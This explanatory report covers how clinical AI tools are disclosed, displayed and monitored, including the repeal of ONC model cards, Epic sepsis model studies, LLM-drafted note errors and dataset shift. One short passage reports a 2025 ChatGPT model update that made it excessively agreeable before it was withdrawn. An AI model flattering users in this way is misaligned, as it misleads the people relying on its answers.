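The proposal drew more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Many concerned other parts of the proposal, but the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged. State attorneys general also objected. In a letter of 27 February 2026, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) likened model cards to nutrition labels and noted that ONC had introduced them in response to the spread of automated tools trained on health records. Hospitals and clinicians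 argued that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI products themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, effective 28 December, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The rule abolishes the model card completely, along with the duty to manage risks, though opponents won on much else. ONC removed only 14 of its 60 certification criteria, instead of the planned 34, and kept the privacy and security criteria that the hospital association had also defended. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports estimated savings of $1.55 billion for the whole rule, counted indefinitely into the future, but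 gives no separate figure for the model cards.

ONC mainly argued that clinicians made little use of the cards, according to developers. It added that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The developers stood to save money, which weakens their evidence about use. Some commenters also said that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy, approve and monitor AI. Under HTI-1, developers were to give access to a limited set of identified users, as Healthcare Dive reported when ONC issued the rule. But the government had promoted the rule as a way to inform clinical users, so it was fair to ask whether they had read the cards.

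Some developers will probably keep publishing model cards, but hospitals that want to be sure of getting one now have to put it in the contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring all 31 attributes at purchase and again with every update. A large hospital group can insist on that, but a small independent hospital that depends on one record-keeping company for everything has less bargaining power and is less likely to have staff who could test the model themselves. Legal 500 notes that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, though it is unclear whether the rule would restore any disclosure duty.

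### Europe's instructions for use and the FDA's labels

The European Union has kept its disclosure duty but postponed it. Article 13 of its AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to supply clear and complete instructions for use. These must state the intended purpose, the accuracy the developer measured and any foreseeable circumstances that could make the system dangerous. They must also cover planned changes, human oversight and software updates and, where appropriate, the training data and the performance for particular groups of people. The instructions are for the "deployer", which will usually be the hospital, so someone there still has to pass the important parts on to clinicians.

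The Act classifies a medical AI system as high-risk if it needs an independent assessment before sale and is either a medical device or a safety component of one. That includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. A program that only drafts notes may fall outside both groups.

The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements would not apply directly, so Article 13 may never apply to most medical AI. European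 device law already requires instructions for use, but with less detail about data and algorithms.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that manufacturers use labeling to tell users that a device contains AI, explain its inputs and outputs, describe how they developed and tested the model, and report its performance and known limitations. The guidance includes a sample model card, but manufacturers do not have to use one, and FDA guidance is generally not binding. The draft covers only products that count as medical devices. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools inside the patient record do not qualify, so for those tools the end of HTI-1 leaves the non-discrimination rule as the only federal safeguard.

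### Notice of updates

Even a good label goes out of date when the developer changes the product. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model, changing how it defined the onset of sepsis, reducing its reliance on antibiotic orders and advising hospitals to train it on their own patients. Two hospitals using Epic's sepsis model could then be running versions with different inputs and definitions of sepsis onset. A doctor who had read the Michigan results would need the version number to know whether they applied.

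Updates to language models can be harder to spot. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in a way that made it excessively agreeable. It withdrew the update within days. The company later said the update had done well in its standard tests, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. ChatGPT is a general consumer product, but companies that sell note-drafting software to hospitals often build it on another company's language model, and may get little warning when that model changes.

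Suppose a hospital uses such a program to draft discharge summaries. After an update, the drafts get shorter and no longer list medicines that doctors stopped during the stay. The patients, records and hospital software haven't changed, so an IT team checking the incoming data would find nothing unusual. A family doctor who doesn't know that a drug was stopped for causing bleeding might restart it. If the vendor had announced the update, the ward would have known to compare a few drafts with the full record.

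New functions need notice as well, even when the old ones still work perfectly. A hospital may have tested a program for transcribing consultations, and then find that it has begun to suggest diagnoses. The earlier tests say nothing about whether those suggestions are any good. At a minimum, a vendor should tell the hospital before the change:

- what will change and on what date, including any change in the underlying language model
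- how the old and new versions performed on the same set of cases
- whether the alert threshold still produces about the same number of alerts
- how to switch off a new function or return to the old version

FDA rules cover part of this for medical devices. A manufacturer can get advance approval for a plan of specified changes, then make those changes without a new application for each one. In guidance on these plans finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to keep users informed about the changes they make. Unregulated drafting tools have no equivalent, so the hospital again depends on its contract.

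### Does disclosure change what clinicians do?

The best experimental evidence that telling users about a system's failures can help them comes from people who were not clinicians. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) had 225 people judge reviews, satellite images or pictures of birds with an AI system's help. Some also received short descriptions of where the system tended to fail. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them catch the system's errors and encouraging them to rely on it where it was strong. This supports listing known failures on a label. But the participants saw the descriptions while they worked and had no other tasks, whereas a nurse on a night shift has other duties and may have read the label six months earlier.

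ONC's claim that clinicians seldom opened the cards is evidence against this, and it fits the interviews, in which participants said that clinicians may ignore information that is hard to reach. Neither shows that clinicians would ignore a short warning placed next to the score. At Duke, talking with users revealed a dangerous use and led to a written warning, which is encouraging, but the evaluation did not measure whether the warning changed anyone's decisions.

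Disclosure may do more good through governance committees, which have time to read it and can refuse to buy a product. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found in a national survey from 2023 that only 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias. For hospitals that have not run these tests, the developer's figures may be the only evidence.

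Developers can build some limits into the software instead of relying on clinicians to read a warning. A model that nobody has tested on children can return no score for anyone under 18. The heart-attack model could stop when troponin results arrive under the new assay's code or in a different unit, and display a message asking the hospital to contact the developer. Developers would still need written warnings for problems the software cannot detect, such as a doctor using a low score as a reason to send a patient home.

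## How should a system's output be shown and read?

A label gives average figures for a system, but a clinician has to decide what one alert means for one patient. The chance that an alert is right depends on the system's sensitivity, but also on how common the condition is and where the hospital has set the alert threshold. A clinician can easily mistake "sensitivity 33%" for that chance.

### Reading a sepsis alert

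In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They treated a score of 6 or more as an alert. With that threshold, the model's sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays.

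These percentages are easier to understand as numbers of patients. Out of 1,000 admissions, 70 patients develop sepsis. The model flags 23 of them and misses 47. It also flags 17% of the 930 patients without sepsis, which adds about 158 false alarms. About one in eight of the 181 flagged patients therefore has sepsis. In the study itself, 843 of the 6,971 flagged stays were sepsis cases, which is nearly the same proportion.

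A patient without an alert is only slightly less likely than average to have sepsis. The 819 unflagged patients include the 47 missed cases, so the risk falls from 7% to just under 6%. The researchers reported a negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition) of 95%, which is only slightly higher than the 93% of all patients who did not have sepsis.

The table shows what happens per 1,000 admissions when the threshold or the proportion of patients with sepsis changes. The rows for the lower and higher thresholds are based on the assumption that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The last two rows keep Michigan's sensitivity and specificity but change how common sepsis is.

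| Situation | Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's threshold | 70 | 23 | 158 | 47 | 13% |
| Lower threshold | 70 | 42 | 381 | 28 | 10% |
| Higher threshold | 70 | 8 | 47 | 62 | 15% |
| Sepsis in 2% of patients | 20 | 7 | 167 | 13 | 4% |
| Sepsis in 20% of patients | 200 | 66 | 136 | 134 | 33% |

Raising the threshold removes most false alarms, but the model then misses 62 of the 70 cases, and most of its alerts are still wrong. No threshold can reliably separate patients with sepsis from those without it if the model gives both groups similar scores. The frequency of sepsis makes a bigger difference. The same alert is right one time in three on a ward where 20% of patients develop sepsis, but about one time in 26 where 2% do.

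A system might perform worse on a real ward with many sepsis cases than the table suggests, because sensitivity and specificity also vary between groups of patients. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version of the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

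When a condition is very rare, a high negative predictive value means almost nothing. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a 2026 study of a separate model for children, which covered 166,943 emergency visits and 189 cases of sepsis. The model identified 36% of the cases, and 3% of its alerts were correct. The article describes the model's negative predictive value of 99% as somewhat reassuring, but a model that never gave an alert would have scored 99.9%. By these figures, the risk of sepsis was about 11 in 10,000 across all visits and 7 in 10,000 when there was no alert. Epic replied that the study's criteria for sepsis differed from the model's, and that each hospital configures the model for its own patients.

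The same article also presents the adult model's AUROC of 63% in the 2021 study as how often the model correctly flagged sepsis risk, but its sensitivity was only 33%.

### Epic's reply and its second version

Epic disputed the 2021 findings, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It added that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. But Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Michigan's hospital had adopted the same threshold the researchers used, and that it was within the range Epic suggested.

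Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis whom staff might otherwise have missed. The model had flagged these patients, and they had not received antibiotics in time. This is a fair point, but staff would have had to look at about 38 flagged patients to find each one. A late antibiotic also doesn't prove that doctors had overlooked the sepsis, or that an alert would have made them act sooner.

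Part of the dispute was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

Two years later, Epic made the opposite complaint about the threshold in another study, which had found its sepsis model's alerts less timely than those of other scoring systems. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* quotes Epic's reply that the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most of its customers do. Both complaints were reasonable, because a published sensitivity only applies to the threshold used to measure it. A hospital that uses another threshold needs its own figures.

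In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model, a 2022 overhaul, on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Each health system had trained the model on its own patients. To compare the systems, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

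| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold needed | Alerts that are right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 82% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 85% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 90% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 92% |

The new version did better than the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version's AUROC ranged from 65% to 84%. The new version still performed well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, so label leakage seems to affect it much less. But between 74% and 87% of its alerts were still false, depending on the health system, compared with 86% to 93% of the first version's.

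A score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon at these thresholds but not at Emory or MetroHealth, so doctors who change jobs can't rely on their old sense of what a score means. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They point out that although the score runs from 0 to 100, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. No more than half of the alerts were correct at any threshold.

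The choice of definition still mattered. At a balanced threshold, about 11% of alerts were correct under the definition the developers had used for training, compared with about 6% or 7% under two other official definitions. Dutta and colleagues also found less reassuring evidence about leakage. Excluding scores recorded after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 89% to 75%, although excluding scores recorded after orders for cultures or antibiotics made no difference under the training definition.

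In a 2026 review of 22 studies, Epic's sepsis model had an average AUROC of 65%, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic correctly replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. The result is still relevant because, by Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the old sepsis model, and 95 were using the new one.

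### Counting alerts the way a nurse meets them

Most of these studies count each hospital stay once, using the patient's highest score before sepsis began or before discharge. A patient who sets off ten false alerts therefore counts as one false alarm, even though the nurse has dealt with all ten alerts.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) counted both ways. They tested the second version, without local training, on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine in Boston, with an alert threshold of 25. Counted by stay, 14.5% of alerts were right. They then took the highest score from the previous two hours at each hour of a stay and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. Counted this way, only 4% of alerts were right.

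The hourly count is somewhat harsh, because an alert nine hours before sepsis counts as false even if a doctor could have used it well. Local training would probably have improved both results. But the hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences, so a hospital planning staff time should ask for it.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the hourly AUROC fell from 62% to 53%, hardly better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms muted later alerts about the same patients, closer to when sepsis began. For example, a patient might trigger a false alarm on arrival at 8 a.m. and begin to deteriorate at noon. A nurse who had dismissed the first alert would get no other alert until 4 p.m.

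### What Google learned in Thai clinics

Developers can calculate alert rates from records, but they often have to visit a clinic to learn how people get the output and what burden it puts on them. In Thailand, nurses photograph the eyes of people with diabetes to check for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. They used to send the photographs to a specialist and could wait weeks for an answer. Google built a deep-learning system that could read a photograph in minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched the system in use and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*.

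Lighting was an unexpected problem. A good photograph of the retina needs a wide pupil, and pupils widen in the dark, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. The developers had designed the system to reject poor images so that it would not misread them, and it rejected about a fifth of the images that nurses submitted in its first six months. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), Google's own account, also discusses lighting and the images that the system classified as ungradable.

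When the system rejected an image, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for patients who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in the photograph and thought the trip unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing images to get the system to accept them. The developers considered a rejection safe because it avoided a wrong diagnosis, but it was a false alarm for a patient with healthy eyes who lost a day's pay.

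Slow internet connections caused more delay because clinics had to upload each image before the system could read it. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* quotes Beede's advice to study such systems in clinics, with clinicians and patients, before deploying them widely.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study of the system in Thailand's national screening programme, reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening retinopathy. Of 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020, 31.5% got a referral, for reasons that included eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images. Regional retina specialists checked every image as a precaution, so the results are for a system with a safeguard that a small clinic might not have.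 A clinic would need to know how many referrals were for ungradable images, because it could avoid some of those by buying blinds to darken the room.

The fieldwork also suggested changing the output so that trained nurses could use their own judgement in borderline cases, instead of sending every patient with a rejected image to a specialist. That would save some patients a journey, but nurses could miss early disease, so someone would have to check how often this happened.

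### Who receives the warning at Duke

In November 2018 Duke University Hospital's emergency department began using Sepsis Watch, a sepsis model that the hospital's own staff had developed. The warnings went to rapid response nurses, who look after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, rather than straight to the emergency doctors. The nurses watched a colour-coded list of patients on a tablet. When the model rated someone as high risk, a nurse read the patient's record and phoned the emergency doctor. If the doctor agreed that the patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse used the tablet to check that each step happened on time.

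This arrangement kept the software from interrupting doctors, but it gave the nurses a delicate job. Elish and Watkins (2020) describe it in *Repairing Innovation*, a study of the project based on interviews and observation. Nurses who had not seen the patient were phoning doctors, often ones they did not know well, to suggest a diagnosis. They learned to look through the record first, pick a good moment and word the suggestion tactfully. The system would not have worked without these practices, which were not part of the software.

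Sepsis Watch gave a level of risk but no reasons. Nurses wanted to know why the model had flagged a patient, partly because the doctors asked them, so they searched the record for vital signs and test results that would justify the warning. The reasons they found might have had little to do with the model's calculation, but they were still useful. A doctor who hears that a patient has a fever, low blood pressure and rising lactate can decide what to do without knowing how the model works. If the nurse finds nothing, both have reason to doubt the warning.

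*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with nurses and doctors about the system. They judged the model mainly by how accurate and useful it had seemed in their own work, and few were familiar with machine learning. They liked the tablet and said the nurses' ways of passing on warnings had helped, but information did not always flow well between staff, and they had gaps in their knowledge of the model. Personal experience is a reasonable basis for trust if staff find out what happened to the patients, but emergency doctors often don't, because patients move to other wards. An update to the model can also make earlier experience irrelevant.

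Valan, Prakash and colleagues have since tested the model in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025). A second hospital needs good predictions, but it also needs nurses with time to watch the list and doctors who will take their calls.

### Checking a draft written by AI

A system that writes visit notes or summarises charts has no alert threshold, and its output may be several paragraphs long. The system can make things up, which developers call hallucination, or leave things out. A clinician who doubts a sentence can compare it with the recording or the patient's record. But nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing, so the reader has to know it already or search the whole record for it.

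Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*. Their team included staff of Tortus, a company that sells AI note-taking software. A language model wrote 450 notes from consultation transcripts, using 18 set-ups, and clinicians checked every sentence of the notes.

| | Invented | Left out |
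|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors that clinicians rated as major | 84 | 286 |

The rates for invented sentences (1.47%) and omitted sentences (3.45%) have different denominators, so comparing them understates the difference. The average note had 0.4 invented sentences and 3.8 omitted ones. An invented sentence was more likely to be a serious error than an omitted one, but there were over three times as many major omissions as major inventions. The rates are averages over set-ups that the researchers were still improving, and the best set-ups made far fewer major errors.

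Summaries of existing records have had similar problems. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency visits from the doctors' notes, and physicians reviewed the results. Only 33% of the summaries had no errors. Inaccuracies appeared in 10%, hallucinations (invented material) in 42%, and omissions of clinically relevant information in 47%. Hallucinations were most common in the treatment plan, and omissions were most common in the patient's history and physical examination findings.

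Doctors' own summaries also contain errors. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries of the same 100 hospital stays by doctors and by a language model. Reviewers, who did not know which was which, found an average of 2.9 errors in each of the model's summaries and 1.8 in each of the doctors', but rated the two about equally for overall quality. The model's summaries were more concise and easier to follow but less complete, which matters because readers cannot tell from a short, clear summary that something is missing.

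All three studies used models that developers have since replaced, so current products may have lower error rates. How hard it is to spot an omission depends on the reader, not the model. A doctor who signs a visit note the same afternoon may remember chest pain that the note left out. A doctor who opens a summary of a 300-page chart is using it because there is no time to read the chart. A family doctor who receives a discharge summary may have no chart to check.

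Developers can therefore do more about omissions than readers can. They can extract the most important facts directly from the record and show them beside the draft. If a program lists every medicine that doctors started or stopped during a stay, a reader can see at once if the summary omits one. For visit notes, the program can list symptoms that appear in the transcript but not in the note. These lists will include some trivial items and may be incomplete, but checking a list is much easier than searching a chart.

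### Designing the output

#### Timing

An alert is useful only if it arrives while the clinician can still do something new. In the four health systems that tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, the typical correct alert came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A hospital should compare that interval with how long its staff take to respond. An hour's warning is enough if a nearby nurse can act alone, but not if the nurse has to page a doctor and wait for a blood test.

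The rules for muting repeat alerts need as much care as the alert threshold. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, describes a system for general deterioration that updates each patient's risk every 20 minutes and pages staff if the risk is above a threshold. It then sends no more pages about that patient for six hours, which limits alarm fatigue and allows new data to come in. The results from Tufts suggest adding an exception, so that a sharp rise in the patient's score during those hours triggers a new page. A hospital could test the exception on its own past scores before turning it on.

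#### Recipient

The best threshold depends on who gets the alert. A rapid response nurse whose job is to check patients can accept more false alarms than a ward nurse who has to interrupt other work for each one. Epic argued this in its 2021 reply, and on this point it was right. Dutta and colleagues found that the best-balanced threshold was 9 for all visits but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department, so a single threshold is unlikely to suit a whole hospital.

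Hospitals have tried sending alerts to different staff. At two children's emergency departments, an alert interrupted the nurse and prompted clinicians to call a short team meeting about possible sepsis, according to *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025). RWJBarnabas Health, a group of hospitals in New Jersey, sends alerts from Epic's general deterioration score straight to rapid response teams. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* reports that the share of high-risk stays in which a team was called out rose from 25.3% to 37.5% after the group introduced this. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The researchers attribute the fall in deaths to the combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts and automatic calls to the team, according to Rutgers Health's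 *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, although the Becker's headline attributes it to the AI system.

#### Uncertainty

Clinicians need to see what a score has meant for similar patients in their own hospital. "Of 100 patients here with a score like this, about 12 developed sepsis" is harder to misread than "Score: 31". A hospital can work out the figure from a silent trial, in which the system runs on current patients but the people treating them don't see its output.

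The figure shown should apply to the patient's own score as far as possible. The imaginary heart-attack model from earlier in the report has a positive predictive value of 30%, but that is an average over everyone it flags. If the model is well calibrated, a patient with a score of 14%, just above the threshold of 12%, has a 14% chance of a heart attack. Showing 30% beside that patient's name would make the risk look about twice as high as it is.

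A missing score needs to look different from a low one. Epic advises against relying on its second sepsis model in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, so they had no reliable score beforehand. If the screen shows a 0 or a green light for such a patient, staff may think the risk is low. The screen should show that there is no score yet and explain why.

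#### Links to the source data

The nurses at Duke had to search the record before every call. Software can reduce that work by showing recent vital signs and test results next to the score, with times and units. A doctor can then notice that a worrying lactate result is two days old or came from a different assay. The screen should not present these values as the model's reasons for the score unless the developer has checked that they are. Experiments show that explanations can also mislead people, and a persuasive one may strengthen automation bias.

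In a drafted note, each statement can link to the part of the transcript or record it came from. This makes an invented statement quick to check, because its link is missing or leads to text that doesn't support it. The links don't reveal omissions, which need the separate lists.

#### A way to object

A clinician who disagrees with an output should be able to say so on the same screen, in a few seconds. A "dismiss" button is not enough, because people dismiss alerts when they are busy or have already treated the patient, as well as when the alert is wrong. A nurse in Thailand would have needed an option such as "I can read this image". For a drafted note, the obvious choices are "this is wrong" and "something is missing". The second would let developers see omissions that otherwise go unrecorded.

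For the heart-attack model, the whole alert could fit in a few lines:

- **Risk:** about 14 in 100 patients with this score have a heart attack during the visit. The alert threshold is 12.
- **Latest data:** troponin 0.06 nanograms per millilitre at 14:10, blood pressure 105/60 at 14:25, and no earlier troponin result to compare.
- **Suggested action:** repeat the electrocardiogram.
- **Known causes of false alarms:** sepsis and kidney failure.
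- **Your response:** "will repeat", "already done", "another cause explains this", "the data are wrong" or "I disagree".

The hospital should test the list of answers with the staff who will use it, during an ordinary shift. A nurse may point out that the list hides the patient's allergies, or that nobody in the department has a hand free to choose among five answers.

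## What is dataset shift, and why can automated monitoring miss it?

Even a well-designed alert becomes misleading if the patients, tests or records change after the developer trains the model. This mismatch, called dataset shift, can arise when a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere, or gradually within a single hospital. The model usually keeps making predictions without any warning that they have become unreliable. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) call this a silent failure in *dashi*, a paper on software for studying such shifts.

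Hospitals and developers can use monitoring programs to look for these changes, but few developers seem to plan to. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI health-care tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch. Monitoring can catch many shifts, including some that no person would notice, but one kind of shift can leave everything the program checks unchanged.

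### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians write X for a model's inputs and Y for the label, which here is whether a patient has the condition. P(X) is how often each combination of inputs occurs, and P(Y) is how common the condition is. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, is the share of patients with particular inputs who have the condition. A risk score is an estimate of P(Y|X). P(X|Y) is the probability of particular inputs given the label, such as the share of patients with sepsis who have a fever.

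Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, define three kinds of shift by what changes and what stays the same:

- Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a hospital uses a model on young adults that learned mostly from elderly patients.
- Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. During an outbreak, a disease becomes more common, but the people who have it look the same as before.
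- Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. A new guideline might lead doctors to give a different diagnosis to patients with the same findings.

*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) describes other named types of shift as one or more of these. Real events often combine them. When the hospital in Bonn changed its troponin assay, far more patients had a detectable result, which is a change in P(X), and a detectable result became weaker evidence of a heart attack, which is a change in P(Y|X).

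Covariate shift can make a model less accurate even though the relationship between patients' characteristics and their outcomes hasn't changed, because the model may have learned that relationship badly for patients who were rare in its training data. If only 50 of its 40,000 training records came from people under 30, its predictions for them are close to guesswork, and a hospital with many young patients will get many unreliable predictions.

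Label shift makes a model's risk estimates too high or too low. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used in one where 20% do. Suppose a certain set of test results occurs in 45% of patients with sepsis and 5% of the others. Among 1,000 patients in the first hospital, 45 with sepsis and 45 without it have these results, so the model estimates their risk at 50%. Among 1,000 patients in the second hospital, 90 with sepsis and 40 without it have them, so the true risk is 69%. A program that monitors the inputs may detect this change, because the number of patients with these results rises from 90 to 130.

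Concept shift can be much harder to detect. Imagine a model whose only input is whether a patient has a fever. Each month a hospital sees 1,000 patients. Of these, 100 have a fever, and 40 of those have bacterial sepsis. The model learns to give feverish patients a 40% risk of bacterial sepsis. Then a viral epidemic begins. The hospital still sees 100 feverish patients a month, but most now have the virus and only 10 have bacterial sepsis.

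The model still gives each of the 100 patients a risk of 40%, four times the true figure. In both months, a monitor of the model's inputs would count 100 fevers and a monitor of its outputs would count 100 scores of 40%, so neither would raise an alarm. The only way to discover the change is to find out what was wrong with the patients.

In a real epidemic, the number of fevers would probably change too, as would other inputs such as patients' ages or white-cell counts. A monitor therefore has more chances to detect a shift when the model has many inputs. But the changes can partly cancel out if patients with the new disease come in while people with other illnesses stay at home.

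### Examples since the 1970s

One of the first computer programs for diagnosis ran into dataset shift within a few years. Tim de Dombal's team at the University of Leeds built the program, later known as AAPHelp, to suggest causes of sudden abdominal pain. *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (2026) explains that clinicians recorded the patient's signs and symptoms on a paper form, and someone entered them into the computer. The program was a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies how common each possible diagnosis is by how often patients with that diagnosis have each of the recorded symptoms. In the notation above, it combines P(Y) with P(X|Y).

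*Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) reports that a Leeds team's computer program correctly diagnosed 91.8% of 304 patients, a higher rate than specialist surgeons achieved. When doctors in Copenhagen tried the program, it was right 65% of the time. Lilford describes the case in *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on ‘Big Data’, Machine Learning*, a summary of Lea and Jones's 2024 article "Mind the Gap" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He attributes the drop to differences in patients' ages, the mix of men and women, and which patients other doctors referred. Each of these differences could make the Leeds figures wrong for Denmark. The Leeds team later trained the program on larger and more varied data.

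Image models can rely on details that nobody meant to include. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of a model that looked for hip fractures on X-rays. The model received only the images, but it had learned to recognise the scanner's make and model and the date of the order, and it relied heavily on them. Such details can predict a fracture if, for example, the emergency department has its own scanner. The model did significantly worse when the researchers compared patients with and without fractures who matched on these details. Replacing a hospital's scanner could therefore suddenly make the model less accurate, although the study did not observe this.

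Finlayson and colleagues also cite a case in which a model did fail suddenly. The model used laboratory tests and vital signs to predict which intensive care patients would die. Its performance dropped sharply when the hospital switched its record software from CareVue to MetaVision. The patients had not changed, but the new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. The model worked with both products once the researchers changed how they prepared its inputs.

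Changes in diagnosis codes can affect many hospitals at once. The abrupt changes in recorded diagnoses mentioned earlier appeared in insurance claims for more than 18 million adults when the United States moved from the ninth edition of the international disease codes (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10). A developer who trained a model on ICD-9 codes would have to map each code to its nearest ICD-10 equivalent, and some have no exact match.

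Automated checks could have caught most of these failures quickly, because the new scanner, software and codes leave traces in the data and IT staff usually know the date of the switch. A change in referral patterns or in what a fever indicates is harder to catch this way because it has no specific start date.

### How monitors work

#### Comparing old and new data

The commonest approach is a two-sample test, which checks whether two batches of patients could plausibly come from the same population:

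1. Take a reference batch from a time when the model worked well, and a recent batch.
2. Turn each patient or image into a short list of numbers.
3. Calculate how far apart the two batches are.
4. Shuffle all the patients together, split them at random into two new batches and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times.
5. Raise an alarm if the real distance is larger than nearly all the distances between shuffled batches.

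If 9 of 999 shuffles produce a distance at least as large as the one in the unshuffled data, the p-value is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.01. Many monitors raise an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05. The distance can be a simple difference between averages. For images, researchers often use the maximum mean discrepancy, which can also detect differences in the data's spread and shape.

Small batches differ so much by chance that a real shift does not stand out, but waiting for bigger batches delays the alarm. Running many tests also produces false alarms. A hospital that tested each of 91 inputs every week at a significance threshold of 0.05 would get four or five false alarms a week even if nothing had changed. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical methods that limit false alarms across many monitors, but stricter limits make each monitor less sensitive.

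Testing each input separately can also miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose a tenth of patients have a fever and a tenth have low blood pressure. If the same patients used to have both signs, but now different patients have each one, the separate counts will not change, even though having both signs is far more worrying than having either alone. Fernández-Narro and colleagues warn that routine data-quality checks, which examine one variable at a time, are poor at finding such changes.

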